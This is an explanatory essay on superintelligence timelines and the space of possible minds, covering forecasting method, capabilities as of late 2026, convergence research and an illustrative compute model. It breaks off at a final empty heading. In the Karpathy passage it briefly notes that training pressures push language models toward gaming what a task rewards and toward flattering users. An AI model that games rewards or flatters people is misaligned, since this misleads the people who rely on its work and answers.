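# Will superintelligent AI arrive before 2050? Why the range of possible minds makes the date hard to estimate

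## What is being forecast, and where AI stands in December 2026

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. No such system exists. Researchers, company heads and forecasters disagree about whether one will exist before 2050, and their estimates range from a year or two away to many decades away.

Some of that spread comes from disagreement about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same word for different levels of ability, name a single year when they have a wide range in mind, or leave out the possibility that governments stop the work.

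### AGI and superintelligence

The idea dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

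In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. It could run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and scientific communities don't qualify because, although they do things no individual could, they do many other things worse than one brain does, such as holding a conversation in real time. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, would count a massive cluster of AIs that together outsmart all 8 billion people, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This difference now matters in practice because a thousand copies of a model can work on one job. A cluster that only gets through more work than any person would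 still not meet Bostrom's definition.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, makes one of the few attempts to quantify "greatly" in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Under its definition, the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is clearer than "greatly", but nobody has a scale of general ability on which to measure either gap.

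Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence and means AI that matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", is looser in one respect, because "most" leaves room for many jobs that the system cannot do. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argued in early 2026 that the models of the day did not meet even that definition, but she avoids the term because she finds it too watered down. She prefers to forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs that could keep the power stations and chip factories running and go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thought this more likely than not within ten years. Her test leaves much less room for interpretation than "AGI", but it also depends on robots and factories, so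 an AI could be superintelligent for some time before it passed.

Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that the path goes through it, but once they reach the first haze they can disagree about whether they are inside. Ord says this disagreement has already begun over AGI. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best systems at the time already counted as AGI. Superintelligence also has a blurred lower boundary, but everyone can agree once AI is well past it, so it is a better target for a question about 2050.

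### The milestones that forecasters separate

Much of the recent forecasting concerns neither AGI nor superintelligence directly. It concerns the automation of AI companies' own work, because that could speed up everything after it. The main milestones, roughly in the order in which most forecasters expect them, are these:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coding | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
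| Automated AI research | The company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI |
| AGI | AI matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks |
| Top-expert level | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains |
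| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |

The test for automated coding comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The test for automated research comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for an AI that passes. Both tests are useful because a company could in principle judge whether it has met them.

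Forecasters disagree about how much time separates one row from the next. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, the step from automated research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration fades and the step has to wait for more computing power. A forecast of automated research in 2027 is therefore not a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, although headline writers often treat it as one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these debates in his newsletter thezvi, lists other events that people count down to, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

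The wording of a question alone can change the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is mostly a set of tasks.

### How to read a timeline

In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. A forecaster assigns a probability to each coming year and to "never", and these add up to 100%. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having been reached. The tails are the dates far from the median. The late tail is nearly always longer in AI forecasts, because a milestone can't be reached earlier than today but could be delayed for centuries.

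Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is usually grouped with those who expect very early dates, but his forecast for top-expert-level AI covers a wide range. As Forethought reported it earlier in 2026, the forecast peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord comments that a smart policymaker would take this to mean that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, and that this is a better summary than "four years".

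In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents could answer "never" instead of giving a year, and 16.5% did so for the 90% mark. They may still think such machines are possible, because the answer means only that their confidence never reaches 90%. The survey's averages leave out these answers, which makes the group's forecasts look somewhat earlier and more certain than they were.

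Because a median is one point on a curve, two people can share it and agree on little else. Suppose that Anna and Boris both give 2035 as their median date for superintelligence:

| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Boris | 35% | 50% | 62% | 38% |

Anna thinks known methods will work and the engineering will take about a decade. Boris thinks present methods may be almost enough, but that if they are not, something is missing and nobody can say how long it will take to find. His probability that superintelligence arrives in the next few years is seven times hers, and his probability that it has not arrived by 2050 is nineteen times hers.

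The same events will also change their forecasts by different amounts. If 2030 ends and superintelligent AI has not arrived, each must remove the probability they gave to the years through 2030 and rescale the rest. Anna's chance for 2050 becomes (98 − 5) / 95, which is still about 98%, while Boris's falls to (62 − 35) / 65, or about 42%.

Many published forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to supply the missing probabilities. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2050 if nobody slows the work, a 40% chance if governments slow it, and a 30% chance that governments will do so. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 ×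 0.4 = 0.68. Two forecasters who agree entirely about the technology can still differ by ten or twenty percentage points because they disagree about politics.

### How developers make current models

Today's leading systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict the next token. Developers measure the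 size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

Much of the further training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can do the checking, as with a mathematical answer or code that can be tested. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Anyone forecasting only from the size of training runs would have missed those gains.

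In this way the models learned to reason at run time. Before it answers, a model writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, and can try an approach, find the mistake and start again. Using more computation on a question generally produces a better answer, so a model's ability now depends partly on how much computation its user can pay for.

An agent is such a model run in a loop. Software lets the model run programs, search the web or edit files, then feeds back the results so that it can choose its next action, until the job is done or the agent gives up. Several agents can divide a job among them. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an agent keeps what it learns from one day to the next only as notes it can reread, whereas a human employee would get better at the job. Cotra's newsletter lists learning on the job and flexible long-term memory as the core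 abilities in which agents still lagged humans in early 2026.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The most startling results have been in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November, by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September.

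Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, two organisations from the Lean community had certified it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, and that separate programs then validated the proof. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

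Alpöge steered work on the proof towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the result.

The implications for superintelligence are harder to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, pointed out in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He thinks the methods should also work for anything that can be definitively tested, including building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.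 The proof is consistent with both views, which differ on how much intellectual work has answers that a machine can check, as mathematics does.

Agents have taken on large engineering jobs. In one demonstration of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers and an installer. In another, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* also lists three working electronic devices that the model designed. The model can also control robots, even on some tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

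AI is still weak at judgement and at messy work. Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biological research. In the passages that thezvi reproduces in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model cites literature that is only superficially relevant and mistakes minor variations on existing work for novel ideas. These failures matter for automating research, where choosing the right experiment is as important as running it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work there is far messier than the benchmarks, that AI can manage only much shorter stretches of it, and that the gap between forecast and practice is widening. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who writes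 about the practical use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a fitting term for a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but misjudge which of its own ideas are new.

### Why 2050 now looks late

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for machines that could do most human professions, and they expected superintelligence some time after that. Cotra's influential 2020 estimate for transformative AI, which she based on the computing power of the brain, also had a median of 2050.

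The year 2045 is now at the late end of many forecasters' ranges. Forethought's essay gives Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines, and his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-level AI will arrive before 2028. Others have changed their views much less. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

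For anyone whose median falls in the 2030s, the probability of superintelligence before 2050 depends mainly on the late tail of their forecast. Anna and Boris agreed about 2035 but differed by 36 percentage points on 2050, because Boris took seriously the chance that general intelligence needs an ingredient nobody has found.

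## What is known about the space of possible minds

Whether general intelligence needs an undiscovered ingredient depends on what kinds of systems can be intelligent and how hard they are to find. Philosophers and computer scientists discuss these questions using the phrase "the space of possible minds", which comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the roboticist Murray Shanahan includes the animals on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligence, every form of intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

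Nobody has surveyed the space of possible minds. The literature consists of a few theoretical accounts, some mathematics about programs, and recent experiments on whether different AI systems come to organise information in the same way.

### Maps of the space

In 1984 Sloman argued that the space has a structure worth studying. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman saw many discontinuities in it, and rejected both a single line between things with minds and things without and a smooth scale from one to the other. The discontinuities are easy to see in some of the properties he used to divide the space, such as whether a system can model other agents, draw logical inferences, put off a goal until later, or have motives about its own motives. Nobody has measured how wide the gaps are, but if Sloman is right, a steady rise in performance can stall at a gap that small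 improvements don't cross, and a modest change of design can bring in a new ability all at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known map of possible minds in 2008. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. Larger regions around the dot contain enhanced humans and their possible descendants, and the much larger space of minds in general surrounds those. Natural selection lies outside the space of minds, in a wider space of optimisation processes, because it produces intricate designs without thinking. Yudkowsky argued that two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia, and concluded that "AI" is a poor category because it covers nearly everything on the map.

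He backed this up by counting possible minds whose descriptions fit in a trillion bits or fewer. There are more than 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of that length or less, so a claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

This argument works well against people who predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. But a large number of strings doesn't prove that a claim about all minds is false. Most of the strings are not minds, and some such claims are true however many strings there are. For example, no mind that runs on a computer can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The count also doesn't show how many of the minds are intelligent, or whether anyone could find an intelligent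 one by 2050.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the idea of a space more exact by treating minds as programs. He argues that if physical processes produce the human mind, then a program can accurately simulate it. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which is also a whole number, so each mind has its own number. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he takes one whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the favourite number to N + 1, and repeats. The minds are therefore countably infinite, meaning that the list of them never ends but every mind has a definite place on it. In a second proof, he creates new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after each step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

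Both proofs are sound if minds that differ only in their favourite number count as different minds. But near-copies like these add nothing to the range of abilities, so an infinite number of possible minds doesn't imply a wide range of abilities.

In his 2016 essay *Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan considers whether people would recognise a strange mind if they met one. He plots systems by how human-like they are and how much capacity for consciousness they have. The region for systems with some consciousness but very little human-likeness has no examples. He calls it the "void of inscrutability", and he thinks that talk of consciousness has no use there, because people can apply it only where they can make out purposeful behaviour. Suppose that explorers bring back a featureless white cube from the Moon. Scientists might in time discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation, that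 the computation simulates a small world with an agent in it, and that they can insert an object into that world and interact with the agent. Until then, they would know only that the cube was warm. Superintelligence doesn't require consciousness, but intelligence in a strange mind would also be hard to recognise, since a test of ability needs goals and outputs that the tester understands. Any list of known minds will therefore favour those that resemble human minds.

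In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares animals and language models by the pressures that shaped them. Natural selection shaped animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, compete for status and mates, and keep track of friends and enemies. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then reward them for solving set problems, which encourages them to guess at what the task rewards. Companies also keep the versions that users like, which encourages flattery. Karpathy thinks that in the long run these pressures matter more than the difference between brain tissue and computer hardware.

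He explains the uneven abilities of language models in the same way. An animal may die if it fails at any task, but a model stays in use even if it miscounts the letters in a word. This contrast is slightly overstated, because most animals are specialists and face no selection pressure for skills they don't need, such as arithmetic.

Karpathy describes language models as humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but a muddled one, because the models learned from things that humans made. This seriously limits how far we can generalise from the two known kinds of broad intelligence, since the second is partly a copy of the first, not a fully independent example.

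### Are most possible minds smarter than humans?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) conclude in *Artificial Fun* that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They treat minds as cognitive algorithms and note that a human mind can perform only a limited number of these. If they are right, a search that landed at a random point in the space would probably find a mind smarter than the people who started it.

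These premises show only that most possible minds are not human. Yampolskiy's proofs produce infinitely many unintelligent minds. For example, a program as intelligent as a mouse could store a number, and each different number would make it a different mind. Adding ever-longer delays to an ordinary human mind produces a series in which each mind is slower than the one before. *The Universe of Minds* also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so some minds have too many states for a human ever to understand fully. But a mind could have that many states because it had memorised an enormous telephone directory, so the number of states doesn't show that it is more intelligent than a human.

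There are infinitely many minds below the human level and, if intelligence has no ceiling near that level, infinitely many above it. To say which group is larger, we need a way to weigh them. For a finite set, the natural choice is a uniform measure, which gives every member the same probability. A countably infinite set has no uniform measure. The probabilities must add up to 1, but if every mind has the same probability *p*, they add up to zero when *p* is zero and to infinity when *p* is any positive number.

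One could instead list all minds and calculate what fraction are smarter than humans among the first million, the first billion and so on, but the result would depend on the order of the list. The fraction approaches one half if smart and dull minds alternate, and one tenth if nine dull minds follow every smart one, even though both lists contain the same minds.

The claim therefore depends on how possible minds are weighted. A standard choice in the theory of inductive reasoning gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The shortest programs that count as minds then receive most of the weight. These might be very simple minds or, if running time is ignored, brute-force searchers that could outthink any human.

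Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the set of strings finite, so each string can be given the same weight, but this weighting still favours the minds with the shortest programs. Many of the strings under the limit consist of a short program followed by junk that the computer never reads. If one mind needs 1,000 fewer bits than another, it has 2^1,000 times as many padded versions.

The word "smarter" is also ambiguous, because a mind can be ahead of humans in some abilities and behind in others. Yampolskiy quotes the Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel, who imagines a space with a separate axis for every ability. A superintelligence has to be far ahead of humans on nearly all of these axes. Suppose there are 100 abilities, and a mind picked by some agreed method has an even chance of beating humans at each. If the abilities are independent, its chance of beating humans at all 100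 is 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. If a single underlying factor controls them all, its chance is one half. Human test scores show a strong general factor, but they come from brains of almost identical design and are a poor guide to minds in general.

A forecaster needs to estimate how likely AI developers are to arrive at each design. Nobody can work that out from the size of the space of possible minds.

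### Density, connection, reach and running cost

Even if forecasters agreed on how to weight the possible designs, the arrival of a superintelligent one would still depend on four separate unknowns. Density is the share of designs that are highly capable. Connection is whether small improvements lead from one capable design to the next. Reach is which designs a given search process can find. The fourth unknown is the resources needed to run a design once someone has it. A forecaster can be optimistic about one of these and pessimistic about another.

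The density of minds can't be determined by listing them all. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would go through the whole numbers in order, check whether each one encodes a mind, and keep those that do. But by Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on the check, which would make the procedure possible in principle but would miss any mind that took longer to identify. Engineers can still test the particular programs they build, but their results come from a small and unrepresentative sample. Yampolskiy therefore lists the density and distribution of minds among the open problems for a new field he calls "intellectology".

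How designs connect can matter far more than how common capable ones are. Suppose exactly one string of 1,000 bits is a capable mind. Finding it by random guessing would take about 10^301 attempts. If each correct bit slightly improves performance, a searcher can flip the bits one at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish in 1,000 attempts. If capable minds are just as rare but performance doesn't improve until every bit is right, no method beats guessing.

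Gradient descent has done so well on large neural networks because small changes to the weights generally lead to better performance. In biology, small changes can stop leading to improvements. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with energy, has hardly changed in two billion years, because once many other genes depend on a gene, nearly any change to it does harm. Sloman has suggested studying evolution by looking for the major breaks in design and comparing the designs before and after each.

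The debate over an intelligence explosion is largely about how readily one improvement to a mind leads to another. I. J. Good expected each improvement to lead quickly to the next. Yampolskiy thinks it very likely that a self-improving mind would find many opportunities to improve at first and fewer with each generation. Neither had data on how these opportunities are distributed among possible minds, and both could be right if the opportunities run out only far above the human level.

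Which designs can be reached depends on the search process. Evolution can reach only designs whose ancestors all survived and reproduced. Human engineers can spend ten years on a machine that doesn't work, or abandon a good design and start again. Gradient descent leaves a network's basic architecture as the researchers set it, and it needs a measure of error that it can reduce in small steps. If Boris is right that something is missing, capable designs exist but current training methods can't reach them. Another process might, which is one reason why not knowing the space of possible minds can widen the range of dates to include both earlier and later ones.

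Running cost is the easiest to overlook, and the best illustration is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI receives observations and rewards from an environment it knows nothing about. For its environment it takes into account every program that fits everything observed so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that simple explanations count for more. Each possible policy, meaning a rule for what to do after any observation, then gets a value:

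value of a policy = sum over all fitting programs of 2^−ℓ × (total reward that the program predicts under that policy)

AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. Its full definition fits on one line of mathematical notation, and it would learn to do well in a huge variety of environments. But no computer can run it, because its definition sums over infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to find out which of them will ever produce an output.

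Hutter also defined a time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only agent programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps per action. It does at least as well as any program within those limits whose performance it can prove, but it needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. If *l* is 1,000 bits, about the information in 125 characters of plain text, 2^*l* is roughly 10^301, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Each extra bit doubles the computation, and programs with any serious knowledge in them would be millions or billions of bits long.

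AIXI is therefore very little help in estimating dates, although knowing that a general learner has a short description is sometimes useful. A design matters for 2050 only if people can afford it by then, and AI developers have made progress with methods that lack AIXI's guarantees but need vastly less computation.

### Whether different systems end up alike

Researchers who started in the wrong part of the space would have little hope of finding a good design if good designs had nothing in common, but the starting point matters less if very different systems end up alike. Biologists study the convergent evolution of intelligence in animals for a similar reason. Since at least 2015, AI researchers have tested whether separately trained neural networks learn similar things.

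*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and the lists for inputs it treats as similar are close together. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more competent ones arranged images in much the same way, while the weak ones differed from each other.

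Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images closest to the image according to the vision model and the ten captions closest to the caption according to the language model. They scored agreement as the average fraction of items that appeared in both groups. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, even though most of the vision models had never seen text. The score reached 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained.

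"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can express more representations, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many unusual ones.

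A proof also shows that a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same similarities between events in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. The proof covers a certain family of learning methods, which settle on a measure of similarity known as pointwise mutual information, log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]. This is high when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict. Two events occur together equally often in the pictures and in the descriptions, so the measure is the same for both networks. Real pictures and sentences don't match up so neatly, since a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is very hard to convey in a photograph.

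If fewer designs can do many tasks than can do a few, as the argument from many tasks implies, then highly general minds are rarer than narrow ones. But they may be easier to reach than their rarity suggests if the same pressures drive different methods towards those few designs.

Later work has cut the empirical claim down. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with what they have learned. On several measures, representations with more numbers in them score higher even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, which rises with the number of attempts. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images and captions no longer belonged together, and recorded the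 scores that chance produced. They took the level τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time and rescaled the real score *s* (for measures with a maximum of 1) to

calibrated score = max[(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

The correction made a large difference to measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. For one of these, linear CKA, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models. For the count of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. As the language model's ability increases, the representations in each pair increasingly match in which items are close to which, but not in how far apart the items are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had also seen only a very weak trend with CKA.

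Some larger-scale structure may also converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about structure from agreement about distances. For each model, one of its tests links all the items into a single network with the shortest total length, then checks which links two models share. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this overlap grows with model size, though the trend weakens when the shared links must also be nearly equal in length.

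The important question for forecasting superintelligence is whether more capable models converge more, and the results are mixed. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models after other researchers had reported that this trend failed for newer ones. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 0.46. With careful, detailed captions it was 0.66, and for a test of school science it was 0.73. The trend therefore continues in newer models if the captions describe the pictures properly.

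The correlation did not extend to mathematics. Huh and colleagues had found that models closer to the vision models also did better on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation on the detailed captions. They suggest that the shared structure reflects knowledge of the world, which pictures and text both contain, and that mathematical reasoning depends on it less. Two systems can classify things in the same way and still differ greatly in how well they plan, prove theorems or invent things. AI made its most surprising advances of 2026 in mathematics, and this measure would probably have given a forecaster no warning of them.

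Philosophical critics object to the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may share a statistical model of their observations, but denies that this reveals a single world behind them, and adds that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether a "statistical model of reality" is the sort of thing a representation could converge to. The worry that the agreement is due to chance is weaker after the work of Gröger and colleagues, because agreement about neighbours survived their correction. Forecasters need to know only whether different routes lead to similar designs, whatever the reason, so they can leave the metaphysical question open.

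The networks in these experiments learned by gradient descent, mostly from things that people wrote or chose to photograph, which may limit how far the finding of convergence extends. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking and that the available hardware suits some designs better than others. The models could therefore be converging on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect less convergence among systems built for a single purpose, which can rely on shortcuts, and had not yet seen as much convergence in robotics.

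Systems with less in common would provide a stronger test of convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict how a visual environment will change, and reports some convergence, within limits that depend on the architecture. But humans designed these networks too. Nobody has yet been able to compare them with a capable mind that developed without human data or engineering, and the only candidates on Earth are other animals.

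## How an uncharted space of minds widens the range of dates

Superintelligence will arrive when a search process finds a design that is capable enough and cheap enough to run. Nobody knows how common such designs are, how they connect to one another, which of them current methods can reach, or how much they would cost. A forecaster can still give a range of dates that reflects this uncertainty, and can work out whether a particular gap in knowledge makes early or late dates more likely.

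### From designs to dates

Take the search process to be today's AI research, and measure its effort by effective compute. This is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a twofold gain in efficiency counts as twice the computation. Let E(*t*) be the effective compute available in year *t*, and let R be the amount needed for the first superintelligent design that this research can reach. Superintelligence arrives in the first year in which E(*t*) is at least as large as R, so

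P(arrival by year *t*) = P(R ≤ E(*t*))

Researchers can estimate E(*t*) and roughly predict it a few years ahead, but they can't measure R until somebody has built a superintelligence. The two known kinds of broad intelligence, brains and language models, provide little evidence about R because language models are partly copies of brains. They show that two kinds of design are possible, but not whether another kind would need a thousandth of the resources or a thousand times as much. A reasonable distribution for R therefore covers many factors of ten. Effort takes years or decades to grow across that range, so the possible dates are spread out too.

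The spread of dates depends on how quickly effective compute grows. If it grew by ten orders of magnitude a year, a forecaster could be unsure of R, the amount required, by ten orders of magnitude and still date the arrival to within a year. If it grew by a third of an order of magnitude a year, the same uncertainty would cover thirty years.

### An example with invented numbers

A forecaster at the end of 2026 might think that R lies somewhere between today's effective compute and 10^15 times as much, and give each of the 15 orders of magnitude the same probability (a log-uniform distribution). In this example, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year through 2030, then by 0.3 orders a year, roughly a doubling, because companies can no longer raise their spending so fast. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

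By the end of 2030, research has covered 4 of the 15 orders, so the probability of arrival by then is 4/15, or about 27%. The 19 years from 2031 to 2049 add 19 × 0.3 = 5.7 orders, for a total of 9.7, so the probability of arrival before 2050 is 9.7/15, or about 65%. The median date is in 2042, and the latest possible date is in 2067.

Now suppose the forecaster learns that R is at most five orders of magnitude above today's level. With the same trend in computing, the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030 rises to 4/5, or 80%, and its arrival by early 2034 becomes certain.

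Boris, the forecaster who suspected that something was missing, would object that perhaps no amount of computation would be enough. If there is a 30% chance that he is right, and the 15 orders of magnitude still apply in the other 70% of cases, the probability of arrival before 2050 falls to 0.7 × 65%, or 45%. But researchers would keep looking for other designs. If they have a 2% chance each year of finding one that works, the probability that they succeed within 23 years is 1 − 0.98^23, or 37%. This adds 0.3 × 37%, or 11 percentage points, and brings the total to 56%.

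| What the forecaster believes about R | By end of 2030 | Before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the next 15 orders | 27% | 65% |
| Anywhere in the next 5 orders | 80% | 100% |
| 15 orders, with a 30% chance that no scale is enough | 19% | 45% |
| The same, with a 2% yearly chance of a new design if no scale is enough | 21% | 56% |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice to spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude. If the forecaster had instead given every *amount* of computation up to the 10^15 limit the same probability, nine tenths of the probability would lie in the last order of magnitude, and the chance of arrival before 2050 would be about one in 200,000. Both distributions can be described as treating all possibilities equally, just as different orderings of the list of minds gave different answers about how many are smarter than humans. The logarithmic version is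 more sensible because the uncertainty is about the factor by which a new design would need more or less computation than a known one. But that is a judgement about how computing requirements vary between designs, and it doesn't follow from ignorance alone.

### Why ignorance pushes both ways

In the example, widening the range from 5 orders to 15 made every date later only because all the extra possibilities lay above the old ones. Someone who first believed that R was between 7 and 8 orders above today's level would expect arrival between the end of 2040 and early 2044. If they widened that range to the full 15 orders, their median would stay at 2042, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would rise from zero to 27%, and the chance of arrival before 2050 would fall from 100% to 65%.

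Not knowing how many routes lead to superintelligence, or how many ingredients each route needs, widens the range of plausible dates. A large space of minds may contain many routes, and only one has to work. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of succeeding before 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. But a single route may need several ingredients. If it needs five, and each independently has an 80% chance of being available in time, the chance of getting all five is 33%.

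The chance that at least one of the five routes succeeds depends heavily on how independent they are. If they all depend on the same unsolved problem, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays near 10%. There is evidence that separately trained networks come to organise information alike, which suggests that many starting points lead to the same place. This would help the search if that place is superintelligence, but hurt it if all the routes stop at the same obstacle.

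### Whether the range will narrow in time

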